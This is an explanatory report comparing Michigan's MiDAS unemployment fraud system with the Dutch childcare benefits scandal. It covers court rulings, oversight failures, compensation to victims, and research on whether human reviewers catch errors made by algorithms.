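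These figures come from *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), in which the Council of State (Raad van State) examined its own rulings. The Council had handled few childcare cases when it first accepted the rule in 2011 and 2012. The parents in those cases could prove few or no payments to the childminder. One family could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received.

The Childcare Act did not specify what should happen if parents could account for only part of the money. The Benefits division concluded that these parents had no right to any benefit for that year, and the Council agreed. Its judges reasoned that the law required parents to account for the benefit, pay their own contribution and have a valid contract with the childminder. They also gave weight to parliament's deliberate omission of a hardship clause and to the need to protect public money from fraud. The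 published rulings explained little of this reasoning.

From the end of 2012, the Council also applied the rule to parents who could prove a large part of their costs but not their own contribution. It considered the contribution a core condition of the benefit, because without it childcare would be free, which parliament had not intended. It added that reclaiming only the missing contribution would leave parents with no financial reason to pay it, since they were unlikely to get caught.

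The division had a point about incentives. In the earlier example, a family paid €1,500 of its €2,000 contribution. A proportionate clawback would have been €417, leaving the family €83 better off than if it had paid in full. A modest fine would have removed that advantage. The division instead demanded €10,000, and it demanded the same from parents who had paid but lost a receipt.

The shortfalls in cases before the Council shrank over time, particularly from 2015. In one often cited case, a parent could not account for €190 and had to repay thousands of euros.

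### Why the Council took until 2019 to change course

At least one lower court had objected years earlier. The district court in Rotterdam was already reducing clawbacks to a proportionate amount, and it sent the Council a letter about the problem. Judges from the Council and the district courts discussed the letter in February 2014. The Council never answered it, and its rulings did not address the Rotterdam court's arguments.

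The Council's judges debated the rule intensively in 2014 and again in 2016, but kept it because they believed their earlier interpretation of the law left no room to consider whether a clawback was proportionate. Raad van State calls this a legal trap of the court's own making. Some judges and legal staff recalled that colleagues emphasized consistent case law so heavily that it was hard to question the outcome of a particular case.

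Officials also gave the judges a misleading picture of the consequences. When judges asked what a clawback would mean for a family, the division's representatives routinely replied that parents could get an affordable payment plan unless they had acted with intent or gross negligence. But the tax authority had rejected about two thirds of requests on those grounds. Even parents who got a plan could face forced collection, because the authority ignored some of their other debts when calculating what they could afford.

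The Council's judges rarely saw how collection affected families, because they ruled on the benefit and the clawback while disputes over collection went to the civil courts. They could therefore believe they were approving a manageable debt even when the family was about to lose its car. But they could see the size of the clawbacks, which gave them reason to ask more questions.

The Council softened the rule in some cases. In June 2016 it barred the division from reclaiming benefits after more than five years or because of rounding differences. It also decided that if the division had left a parent's documents untouched for at least three years, it could not blame the parent for any resulting lack of proof.

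From 2015 the judges also steered many cases towards a settlement, and about 100 ended that way. The division might agree, for instance, to make a more favourable decision or offer a payment plan. The settlements helped the parents concerned, but Raad van State concluded that they had kept the Council from abandoning the rule. If the cases with the most unreasonable outcomes were settled, they could not lead to a ruling that would help anyone else. The Council did not register the settlements or tell the district courts about them, so those courts did not know how often the Council was avoiding the rule it had laid down.

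The Ombudsman's 2017 report on the Eindhoven parents had little immediate effect on the Council, probably because the Council had already ruled for parents in those cases. Those rulings concerned the sudden stopping of the benefit, not the all-or-nothing rule.

### The rulings of October 2019 and the self-examinations

On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned the rule in two rulings. The division now had to consider proportionality both when it set a parent's entitlement and when it decided how much to reclaim. One case concerned parents who had received €15,937 in both 2014 and 2015 but could not account for €2,174 in the first year and €8,016 in the second. Under the old rule, they would have lost the full €31,874. If the division reclaimed only the unexplained amounts, they would owe about €10,190.

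The Council made this change by reinterpreting the same provisions, without needing a new law. It invited parents who had lost under the old interpretation to ask the division to reconsider their cases. Most legal scholars who have since commented think the old interpretation was wrong, though a minority defends it. Hardly any had criticised it before the Council changed its position.

In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry criticised the Council. Van Ettekoven (2021), the chair of the Council's judicial division, first responded that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on a point of law. He then led an internal review, which an outside committee monitored. In November 2021, after the review, the Council conceded that it could and should have changed course earlier, and apologised.

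The district courts had published their own review a month earlier. Raad van State quotes its finding that from 2010 to 2013 most of the judges saw little reason to doubt the division's decisions. Parents often had neither proof of payment nor the required contract, and some judges saw strong signs of deliberate abuse. This helps explain how the strict interpretation began, but it poorly explains why the Council still applied it after 2015, when many of the shortfalls were small.

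The Council also considered what would have happened if it had switched earlier. Parents who could prove nothing would still have had to repay everything, and those with large gaps in their proof would still have owed a great deal. An earlier switch would mainly have helped parents who had failed to prove only their own contribution, or part of it.

### Did money discourage a correction?

Michigan's unemployment agency has a contingent fund made up mostly of fraud fines. According to The Guardian, its balance grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. In December 2016, the legislature passed a bill to use $10 million from the fund to balance the state budget, in the same week that the agency revealed how many of its findings had been wrong. Blanchard called this "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless".

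The state therefore had a financial reason to keep collecting fines and avoid reopening cases, since a reversal could mean a refund. This is not evidence that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money. The growth is measured from 2011, two years before MiDAS launched, and the fines included those paid by people who had committed fraud.

If full clawbacks counted towards the Dutch division's savings target, a family with a €500 shortfall could have added €10,000 towards it. However, the director attributed the savings to regular work, and the division had chosen the all-or-nothing rule years before it had the target.

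Money may have made both agencies less inclined to look for errors, but it does not explain the Council of State's rulings, because the Council had no such target and still upheld the rule.

### Waiting for complaints or inspecting routinely

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways a legislature can control the agencies to which it delegates power. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups report problems.

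The U.S. Congress was often accused of neglecting oversight, but McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it was sensibly relying on "fire alarms", or complaints from people affected. Laws are often too vague for an inspector to recognise a violation unless someone complains, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes on their article. A complaint also identifies who has been harmed. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, noted that some scholars still equated delegating power with giving it up, while others assumed that oversight was sufficient.

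Appeals and lawsuits depend on the people harmed to bring them, and in Michigan most never did. Those who did appeal reached a judge who could rule only on their individual case. Steve Gray's 2015 complaint to the U.S. Department of Labor was more promising because the department supervised the whole programme. The department did object to the automated findings, but only after the state agency had stopped making them.

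The state audits of 2016 were closer to an active search for errors than to a response to individual complaints. The auditors did not have to find each error themselves, because much of the evidence was in the results of earlier appeals, which nobody had published as a whole.

A small inspection in 2014 could have been enough to find the errors. If 85 percent of the automated findings were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have contained about 25 wrong ones. But inspectors would have recognized them only by applying a different standard from the agency's. Under MiDAS's logic tree, an unanswered questionnaire counted as proof of fraud, so a reviewer who only checked whether MiDAS had followed its rules would have approved nearly all of those cases.

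In the Netherlands, parents complained and their cases reached the highest court, but the judges considered the rule lawful. A routine inspection based on the case law of the time would have reached the same conclusion. Inspection was more useful for the risk classification model, because parents were unlikely to know that a score had led to the check and so could not complain about it. The data protection authority could describe the model because it had access to the division's systems and staff.

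Complaints can also turn into a long struggle. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems. Institutions often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to challenge them, or made concessions that gave the institutions more time. The sample was chosen from well-documented disputes, so it does not show what usually happens to a complaint. But Michigan's behaviour fits the pattern. Its spokesman denied that the agency had violated federal law, and the state argued that the shutdown was a reason to end the *Zynda* suit while it was still collecting the old debts.

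### How long the delay lasted and what it cost

The main events in Michigan, counted in calendar months from the launch of MiDAS in October 2013, were:

| Event | Date | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| First known warning from a judge | April 2014 | 6 |
| End of automated fraud findings | August 2015 | 22 |
| First audit figures on appeals | February 2016 | 28 |
| Court order to stop collecting | January 2017 | 39 |
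| End of the agency's review | August 2017 | 46 |

Just over 15 months passed between the first warning, on 29 April 2014, and the shutdown in early August 2015. This allows a rough estimate of how many wrongful findings an earlier stop could have prevented. MiDAS decided 40,195 of the unappealed cases in about 22 months, and the agency later reversed 85 percent of them:

- Automated findings per month: 40,195 ÷ 22 = about 1,800
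- Wrongful findings in 15 months: 1,800 × 85% × 15 = about 23,000

This estimate assumes that MiDAS issued findings at an even pace and that the share of wrong ones stayed the same. The true figure would be lower if MiDAS processed many old claims in its first few months, and higher if it sped up later. The estimate also leaves out cases that staff helped to decide, which would add almost 7,000 reversed findings on the same assumptions.

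The agency could not reasonably have shut the system down the day after a single ruling about a "glitch", but it could have spent three months checking other cases before doing so and still avoided about 18,000 wrongful automated findings.

Until August 2015 the agency could say, with some justification, that it did not know how widespread the errors were, although it had the files it needed to find out. After that, the delay was mainly a failure to act. The agency knew enough to stop making automated findings, and in November the Labor Department formally told it that the practice had violated federal rules. But it kept collecting money based on those findings until the court order of January 2017, 17 months after it stopped making them.

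The Dutch delay was longer, with five years and eight months between the discussion of Rotterdam's letter and the October 2019 rulings. The Council knew the legal argument for proportionate clawbacks throughout that time, but it learned only gradually what full clawbacks did to families.

In the Eindhoven case, the minister decided to compensate the parents 27 months after Sandra Palmen wrote her memo. The managers who had the memo did not follow its advice, and for most of that time ministers did not know it existed.

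## What did the sanctions cost people, and how much has been repaid?

Michigan announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement that paid about 3,200 people. The Netherlands has budgeted €11.3 billion to compensate parents and their families, but by September 2026 it was at risk of not finishing by the end of 2027 as planned. Compensation has been less help to people who went bankrupt, and the least help to children who were placed in foster care.

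### Seized refunds and bankruptcies in Michigan

The UIA said it had overpaid Kristen Mendyk $9,355. By February 2014 it had added $22,702 in penalties and $691.15 in interest, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. From May 2014 the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. In December 2016 she filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, which lets a debtor repay what they can under a court-supervised plan. In April 2017 she agreed to pay the agency $6,793.70. If she paid that on top of what it had already taken, she paid $12,777 in total, about $3,400 more than the disputed benefits.

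Patti Jo Cahoo told her lawyer she guessed she might owe about $12,000, and he suggested that she might need bankruptcy protection. With the penalty, her debt was actually $34,475. In September 2016 she filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most of a person's debts, and the court granted the cancellation on 15 January 2017. Less than three weeks later, she received the agency's decision withdrawing the fraud finding.

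Khadija Cole also went bankrupt, making three of the five plaintiffs in that lawsuit. MiDAS may not have caused the bankruptcies, since all three had been out of work and may have had other debts. The link is clearest for Cahoo, because the debt the agency claimed led her lawyer to raise the possibility of bankruptcy.

Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency intercepted while his protest was pending, got all his money back in 2015. Teddy Broe, who joined Bauserman's lawsuit, did not protest when the agency ruled him ineligible in July 2014, and it then demanded more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain that its earlier letters had not reached him.

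### The refunds of 2017

When the UIA finished reviewing its old fraud cases in August 2017, it announced that it would refund $20.8 million, according to SBAM. It had reversed 43,928 determinations, so the refunds averaged about $470 per reversal. The average is probably low because the agency had collected little of what it demanded. For many people, a reversal cancelled a debt and there was nothing to refund. Others still owed an ordinary overpayment after the agency dropped the fraud accusation, which may also have reduced their refunds.

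Refunds also did not cover the losses people suffered while they were without the money. Someone who missed rent and lost their apartment because the agency was garnishing their wages got back only the wages. To be paid for such losses, claimants had to sue for damages, and it was unclear whether Michigan's courts could award them.

### The six-month deadline

Bauserman and two others sued the agency in September 2015. In July 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that they had sued too late. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court partly reversed that ruling, holding that they had six months from when the state first took their property.

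Bauserman sued in time because the deadline ran from when the agency intercepted his refund, three months before the lawsuit. He would have been too late if it had run from when he received the agency's notices, nine months before the lawsuit. Broe was also in time, but the third plaintiff, Karl Williams, was not, because he had first lost money too long before the lawsuit.

The same deadline applied to everyone they hoped to represent, so only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). By then MiDAS had been running for 17 months. The rule excluded anyone whose first loss came earlier, even if the agency kept taking money afterwards, and anyone who had been accused but had lost nothing yet. The agency had initially estimated that the automated findings affected more than 40,000 people, but the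 class had 8,205 eligible members.

Many of the people MiDAS accused did not know that the state had harmed them. A short deadline for suing can be reasonable when people do know, because it lets the state investigate while the evidence is fresh. On timing alone, Mendyk would have had to sue by November 2014, six months after the first seizure, but she says she did not learn of the fraud findings until 2017. She also could not have joined a lawsuit over the system as a whole in 2014, because the first one began in April 2015.

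### The ruling on damages

The case returned to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that a person can claim damages from the state for violating the state constitution. However, a court can't award damages if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides a remedy that protects the right at least as well.

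The agency argued that claimants already had a remedy because they could appeal under the state's unemployment law. Justice Megan Cavanagh replied for the majority that such appeals were for disputing benefit decisions, whereas the plaintiffs alleged that the agency had used MiDAS to take their property without proper notice or a hearing.

Justice David Viviano, joined by Justice Brian Zahra, dissented because he thought the majority had taken over the legislature's role. In his view, a court may order officials to stop violating the constitution, but only lawmakers can create a right to damages. Justice Elizabeth Clement also dissented; she would have kept an older test that weighed several factors and would have denied damages under it.

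Justice Elizabeth Welch agreed with the majority but wanted to keep such claims rare. She wrote that a remedy can be adequate without fully compensating a person, and that a refund was among the remedies that might sometimes be enough. In a future case, an agency that quickly returned the money might therefore avoid paying damages. The majority found no adequate remedy in Bauserman's case, even though he had already been repaid in full.

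The ruling let the lawsuit proceed but did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. Two months later, the legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement, so no court decided that question in *Bauserman*.

### Who received the settlement

Judge Douglas Shapiro approved the settlement on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. With interest it had grown to nearly $21 million, which MIRS reported would be divided roughly as follows:

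| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | $6.6 million |
| Awards for economic loss | $8.8 million |
| Awards for hardship, such as eviction or bankruptcy | $4.4 million |
| Administration and bank fees | The remainder |

Only 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people filed a claim. Their awards for economic loss averaged about $2,745, including a $1,139 supplement that everyone received. MIRS put the average without the supplement at $1,923, but its $5 million total works out to about $1,560 each. Of those who filed, 969 also received a hardship award, which averaged $4,131.

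Jennifer Lord, one of the lawyers, said that every eligible class member would receive more than the agency had seized from them. But the settlement paid nothing to the 4,999 eligible people who did not file, or to the far larger group whom the deadline had excluded.

Nakeya Brown drove from Florida to object. She met the deadline because the IRS had first seized her refund in April 2015. But an administrative law judge had ruled that she was not entitled to benefits because she had quit her job. Brown told Shapiro that she had not quit. He rejected her objection, saying he had no authority to change the earlier decision.

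### What a Dutch parent receives

The Dutch government did not wait for a court to order compensation. Every recognised parent gets the €30,000 minimum, and the fuller assessment by UHT, the body that runs the scheme, determines whether the parent should get more. Palmen described two components of the award:

- Material damages are 25 percent of the amount by which the authority disadvantaged the parent.
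- Immaterial damages are €500 for every half-year between the first bad news about the benefit and UHT's decision.

The family in the earlier example had to repay €10,000 because it could not prove €500 of its own contribution. Its material damages are €2,500. If it got the bill in January 2014 and UHT's decision in January 2024, the 20 half-years between them add €10,000. Even if UHT also returns the €10,000 the family repaid, the total is €22,500, so the family receives the €30,000 minimum.

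By the end of 2025, UHT had awarded these amounts:

| Award | Number of parents |
|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

The average was €40,418 per parent. For all the parents, that comes to about €1.8 billion, less than a sixth of the total budget. Much of the rest is for further damages, debts, other family members and the cost of running the scheme.

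UHT had finished nearly all the assessments by then, except for about 360 that were still open for reasons such as being unable to reach the parent. In surveys, parents gave the assessment an average mark of 7.1 out of 10 and their personal caseworker 8.2. They were less happy with the objection procedure, which they said took very long. Only a minority of those who had been through it thought the outcome did justice to their situation.

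### Claims for further damage

The formula does not depend on whether a parent lost a job, a home or their health, but parents can claim separately for such losses. These claims used to go mainly through a committee, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade (CWS), which examined each one individually. It gave about 550 opinions in 2025, while roughly 8,900 parents had applied before November that year and had not moved to another route. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken about 16 years.

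According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, a commission led by Van Dam advised the cabinet in January 2025 to simplify the system to two routes that would use the same generous scale of fixed amounts. One is run by Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Parents tell SGH their story, and it works out the damage. The other is MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), a government website that opened in December 2025, where parents list their own losses. Both routes are meant to end in an agreement between the parent and the state.

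Fixed amounts save parents from proving exactly what they lost, but can be too low when a loss was unusually large. Since the summer of 2026, parents have therefore been able to ask for an individual calculation instead. They must make a plausible case that the benefit problems caused the loss, and show how large it was. That can mean finding ten-year-old documents, which will be hard for families who got into trouble because they could not produce the right papers.

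The sums are often much larger than the initial award. Of 1,411 agreements SGH had completed after its pilot phase, 926 gave the parent more than €60,000 on top of what UHT had already paid, and 319 of those gave more than €100,000. These parents had probably suffered more than most, but their awards show that the standard €30,000 covered little of the losses of a family that had lost its home or income.

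### Why the work is late

By the end of 2025, 3,348 parents had received compensation for further damage. By 1 June 2026, more than 20,000 had applied, and State Secretary for Finance Sandra Palmen expected about 26,000 to apply in total. The cabinet wants to finish compensating all of them by the end of 2027.

SGH has repeatedly fallen short of what the government planned. The original plan and budget for 2025 assumed 14,000 agreements through SGH, but it completed just over 1,300 that year. In September 2026 it was finishing about 300 cases a month and needed to finish at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH had about 7,250 claims pending that July. At 300 a month, those alone would take two years, until mid-2028, and new claims are still arriving.

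MijnHerstel is quicker and can make an offer within a month, but four out of five parents choose SGH. The ministry had hoped for the reverse. Some parents may prefer to deal with a foundation after what the government did to them, or want somebody to listen to their story. In a set of parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cited a report in *Trouw* that parents at SGH were waiting 180 days before anyone took up their claim.

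Palmen agreed that the process had taken "much too long" for many parents and set up a taskforce to speed it up. She warned that this could also mean asking more of parents and their lawyers. About a thousand parents had registered with SGH without taking the next step, and some lawyers were handling so many cases that they were slowing the process down.

Objections to UHT's decisions are another source of delay. By the end of 2025, UHT had received 19,903 objections and dealt with 11,200. It dealt with about 5,600 in 2025, up from about 3,700 in 2024, but received slightly more new ones, so the backlog grew to about 8,700. UHT agreed wholly or partly with the parent in 37 percent of its formal decisions on objections.

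Parents can demand a penalty payment when UHT misses a legal deadline. Palmen reported that UHT had paid more than €59 million in these penalties by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. UHT lacked the capacity to decide all the cases on time, and the penalties did not increase that capacity. Palmen conceded that the system for further damage had not complied with the law.

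The opposite criticism is that the government has paid too many people. *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, which Palmen disputes. The State Secretary for Finance told parliament in July 2026 that parents would keep their compensation whatever the old records showed, because the government had promised at the start not to reopen positive decisions. But UHT uses the newly found log of letters in objections and court cases. As a result, a parent it recognised before 2024 can keep an award that might be denied to a parent with the same history whose objection is still pending.

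### Debts, children and former partners

Without debt relief, many parents would have had to hand their compensation to creditors. The government therefore cancelled about €1.06 billion in pre-2021 debts to public bodies. It also paid off €215.8 million in arrears to private creditors, such as landlords and banks. It did not take over loans from family and friends, because it is hard to establish how much of such a loan is overdue. Parents who took out these loans to pay the tax authority have to repay them from their compensation or claim the loss as further damage.

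Former partners of recognised parents can receive €10,000. The parents' children receive up to €10,000, depending on their age in July 2023, and 115,368 of them had been paid by the end of 2025. Municipalities also help families with housing, work, health and debts. The cabinet sent parliament a bill in October 2026 that would set clearer deadlines for this help, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

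Families who emigrated are harder to help. Foreign creditors do not have to cooperate with Dutch debt relief, and a foreign government may treat the compensation as wealth and reduce the family's benefits. At the end of 2025, 1,656 emigrated families in 45 countries had registered for support, and 185 had moved back to the Netherlands with the Dutch government's help.

The payment to children is meant as support, not as damages. Until now the government has compensated the whole family's further losses through the parent. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November 2026 the District Court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of one affected parent, in a case the children brought themselves. The ruling concerns one family, but UHT knows of more than 122,000 children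 of recognised parents, so the government could face a new round of claims if other courts follow it. Members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned Palmen about the ruling the following week in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### The difference in scale

Michigan's refunds and settlement total about $41 million, or roughly $1,000 for each of the 40,000 people the agency first thought were affected. The Dutch budget is about €258,000 for each recognised parent. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the Dutch one also covers children, former partners, cancelled debts and the wages of nearly 1,900 staff, while the Michigan one leaves out debts the agency cancelled. But even the minimum Dutch payment is roughly ten times the average that Michigan claimants received for economic loss.

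Michigan mainly returned what it had taken, and paid more only to people who had joined a lawsuit in time. The Dutch scheme compensates parents for how the state treated them, including some who had owed part of the money. Parents could apply until the end of 2023, years after most of the clawbacks, and some later applications were also accepted.

This generous compensation has been slow and expensive to deliver. The Dutch government had budgeted about €7 billion through 2025 and another €4.3 billion for 2026 to 2028. The total of about €11.3 billion was down from €11.6 billion because Palmen lowered it in late 2025, when some of that year's money had not been spent. She expected to need that money later.

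### Children in foster care

Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, recognised victims of the Dutch scandal, were reunited with their daughters only in the summer of 2026. Nora, 12, and Zoë, 13, had been living with a foster family. Nora had been home for two months when she spoke to the current affairs programme EenVandaag for *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

Between 2015 and 2022, the authorities removed more than 2,000 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Statistics Netherlands figures in Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026). Almost 650 of them were still living away from home at the end of June 2022.

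These figures do not show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal. A family with a large debt can lose its house, and the parents can come under severe strain, which could lead to a child's removal. But some of the families may have had serious problems before they received a bill, and poverty may have made both the debt and the removal more likely. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the families with others that had similar incomes and histories but no clawback. That comparison would estimate an average effect, and researchers could not use it to determine why Nora or Zoë had to leave home.

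The count may also be too low. It starts in 2015, although the tax authority was already reclaiming full benefits years earlier. When it ended, the government had recognised only about 25,900 parents, according to a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022), so children whose parents were recognised later may be missing.

The Hamer commission's report, *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice"), examined the removals of children from their homes, and the cabinet announced measures in June 2025. The cabinet acknowledged in a 2026 progress letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, that government interventions had accumulated, starting with the wrongful clawbacks. The same week, it said it would apologise to the children in January 2027.

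In September 2026 the children learned that the authorities would not reassess all the removal files for the time being, although EenVandaag reported that the government had promised to. Later that month a group of them gave members of parliament a letter asking for an independent investigation. More than 300 children of affected parents supported the letter, and Jayla Shanice Opoku, one of those who handed it over, asked for their files to be opened.

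Professor Elianne Zijlstra said in EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) that researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready for years to investigate the children's removal from their homes. She finds it incomprehensible that they have not been able to start. A review could show the children, who spent years away from their parents, what part the debts played in the decision to remove them and whether anyone knew at the time that the debts were wrong.

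## Would human approval beforehand have prevented the harm?

Human approval would probably have spared some of the people MiDAS wrongly accused. But many false findings would have remained unless staff had also stopped treating averaged wages and unanswered forms as proof of fraud. Requiring human approval would have changed little in the Netherlands, because officials already made most of the harmful decisions.

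### What the 85 and 44 percent can show

In its 2017 review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that the computer had resolved and 44 percent of those it had referred to an investigator. If staff caused the whole difference, having investigators handle all 62,784 cases would have reduced the number of reversals from 43,928 to about 27,600, preventing more than a third of the false findings.

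However, the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Claimants who did not return the questionnaire usually got an automatic finding, so investigators probably handled more of the cases in which the claimant had replied. Someone who has explained themselves and is still found to have committed fraud is more likely to be guilty than someone who never saw the form. So the reversal rate could have been lower among the investigators' cases even if their judgement was no better than the computer's.

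The 44 percent reversal rate may also understate how many false accusations staff prevented, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and so left out everyone an investigator had cleared. For example, if MiDAS flags 100 claimants, 85 of them innocent, and accuses them all, the agency later reverses 85 percent of the findings. If an investigator instead clears 73 of the innocent claimants and accuses the other 27 people, 12 of those accusations are false, which is 44 percent. The reversal rate roughly halves, while the number of false accusations falls from 85 to 12.

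An investigator who caught no errors could have produced the same 44 percent reversal rate. If only 44 of the 100 claimants were innocent and the investigator accused everyone, the agency would also reverse 44 percent of the findings. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how many people the investigators cleared, which the agency's published results do not include.

Averaged wages accounted for about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement, according to interim figures that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published in May 2017. Excluding those, the agency reversed about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500 findings, or one in five. A ban on averaged wages would therefore have removed most of the errors that staff had let through. Michelle Davison's case also suggests that the rules needed changing, because employees treated her silence as fraud just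 as MiDAS would have.

Staff decisions can be inaccurate in other programmes too. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that in 2023 U.S. agencies made nearly half of their food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. In the Netherlands, officials assigned the "intent or gross negligence" labels, and nearly all of those in a later sample fell short of current standards. Both findings include procedural faults, but they suggest that a manual system used in place of a bad automated one may also be bad.

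### Do people catch an algorithm's errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on such oversight and concluded that people were mostly unable to do the checking expected of them. He also argued that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable because a human was nominally in charge. He wanted agencies to prove that a proposed form of oversight worked before they relied on it.

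Researchers have since run more of the experiments needed for such proof. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the closest to benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food assistance. A control group worked without a chatbot and got 49 percent right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set how many suggestions were wrong.

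Accurate chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds on the questions that the control group had found easiest.

The caseworkers had trouble telling the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 percent of the hardest questions right, so they must have rejected some good advice. An employee looking at a MiDAS file would have had the same trouble, since a true weekly wage and an averaged one look alike on the screen.

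Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people correct harsh and lenient errors equally well. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, with a list showing which answers were correct.

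When the first mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI gave marks further from the fair one. The difference was 22 percent in the study's regression, but smaller in the plain averages (1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.4). When the first mark was too lenient, believing it came from AI made no significant difference. A false fraud finding is a harsh error, the kind the teachers corrected less when they thought it came from AI. The teachers could also see the right answers, which an examiner at the UIA could not.

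Reviewers are also supposed to catch discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one built to be fair. This gives less reason to expect that Dutch officials would have corrected for the citizenship indicator, even if they had known about it.

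*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports more encouraging evidence from a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which child protection workers decided which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. When the workers could see an algorithm's predictions, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and the paper estimates that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. However, these workers could weigh a prediction against what they knew about the family, whereas a reviewer of many MiDAS cases would have had only a mismatch and an unanswered form.

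In other field studies, people used their discretion in ways that designers had not planned. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, so that the caseworkers would spend more time on those at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers instead put more effort into people likely to find work soon.

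Automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a computer, may also be weaker in real work than in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people online for tasks they had no stake in. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent.

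Staff attitudes may also matter. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found that members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. When they repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they did not find this pattern. The scandal may have made these officials more careful, in which case the result is weak evidence of how their colleagues behaved in 2014.

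The studies suggest that human review catches errors when reviewers have independent information and a reason to use it. Requiring an extra signature on MiDAS findings would not have given reviewers either of these.

### What makes disagreement difficult

A reviewer also has to be free to disagree with the system. CSG's plan would have discouraged this in Michigan by requiring examiners to get a manager's approval whenever they departed from MiDAS.

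*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes similar worries about Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. The government's public register of algorithms emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. One person the researchers consulted pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions caseworkers work under. A caseworker may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality assurance staff then check.

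*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether human oversight is real or only nominal by the documented rate at which reviewers reject recommendations. A low rate can also mean that the system is very accurate and gives reviewers little to reject. But if examiners had approved nearly all of MiDAS's findings, 85 percent of which later did not hold up, the low rate would have shown that the human review had failed as well as the software.

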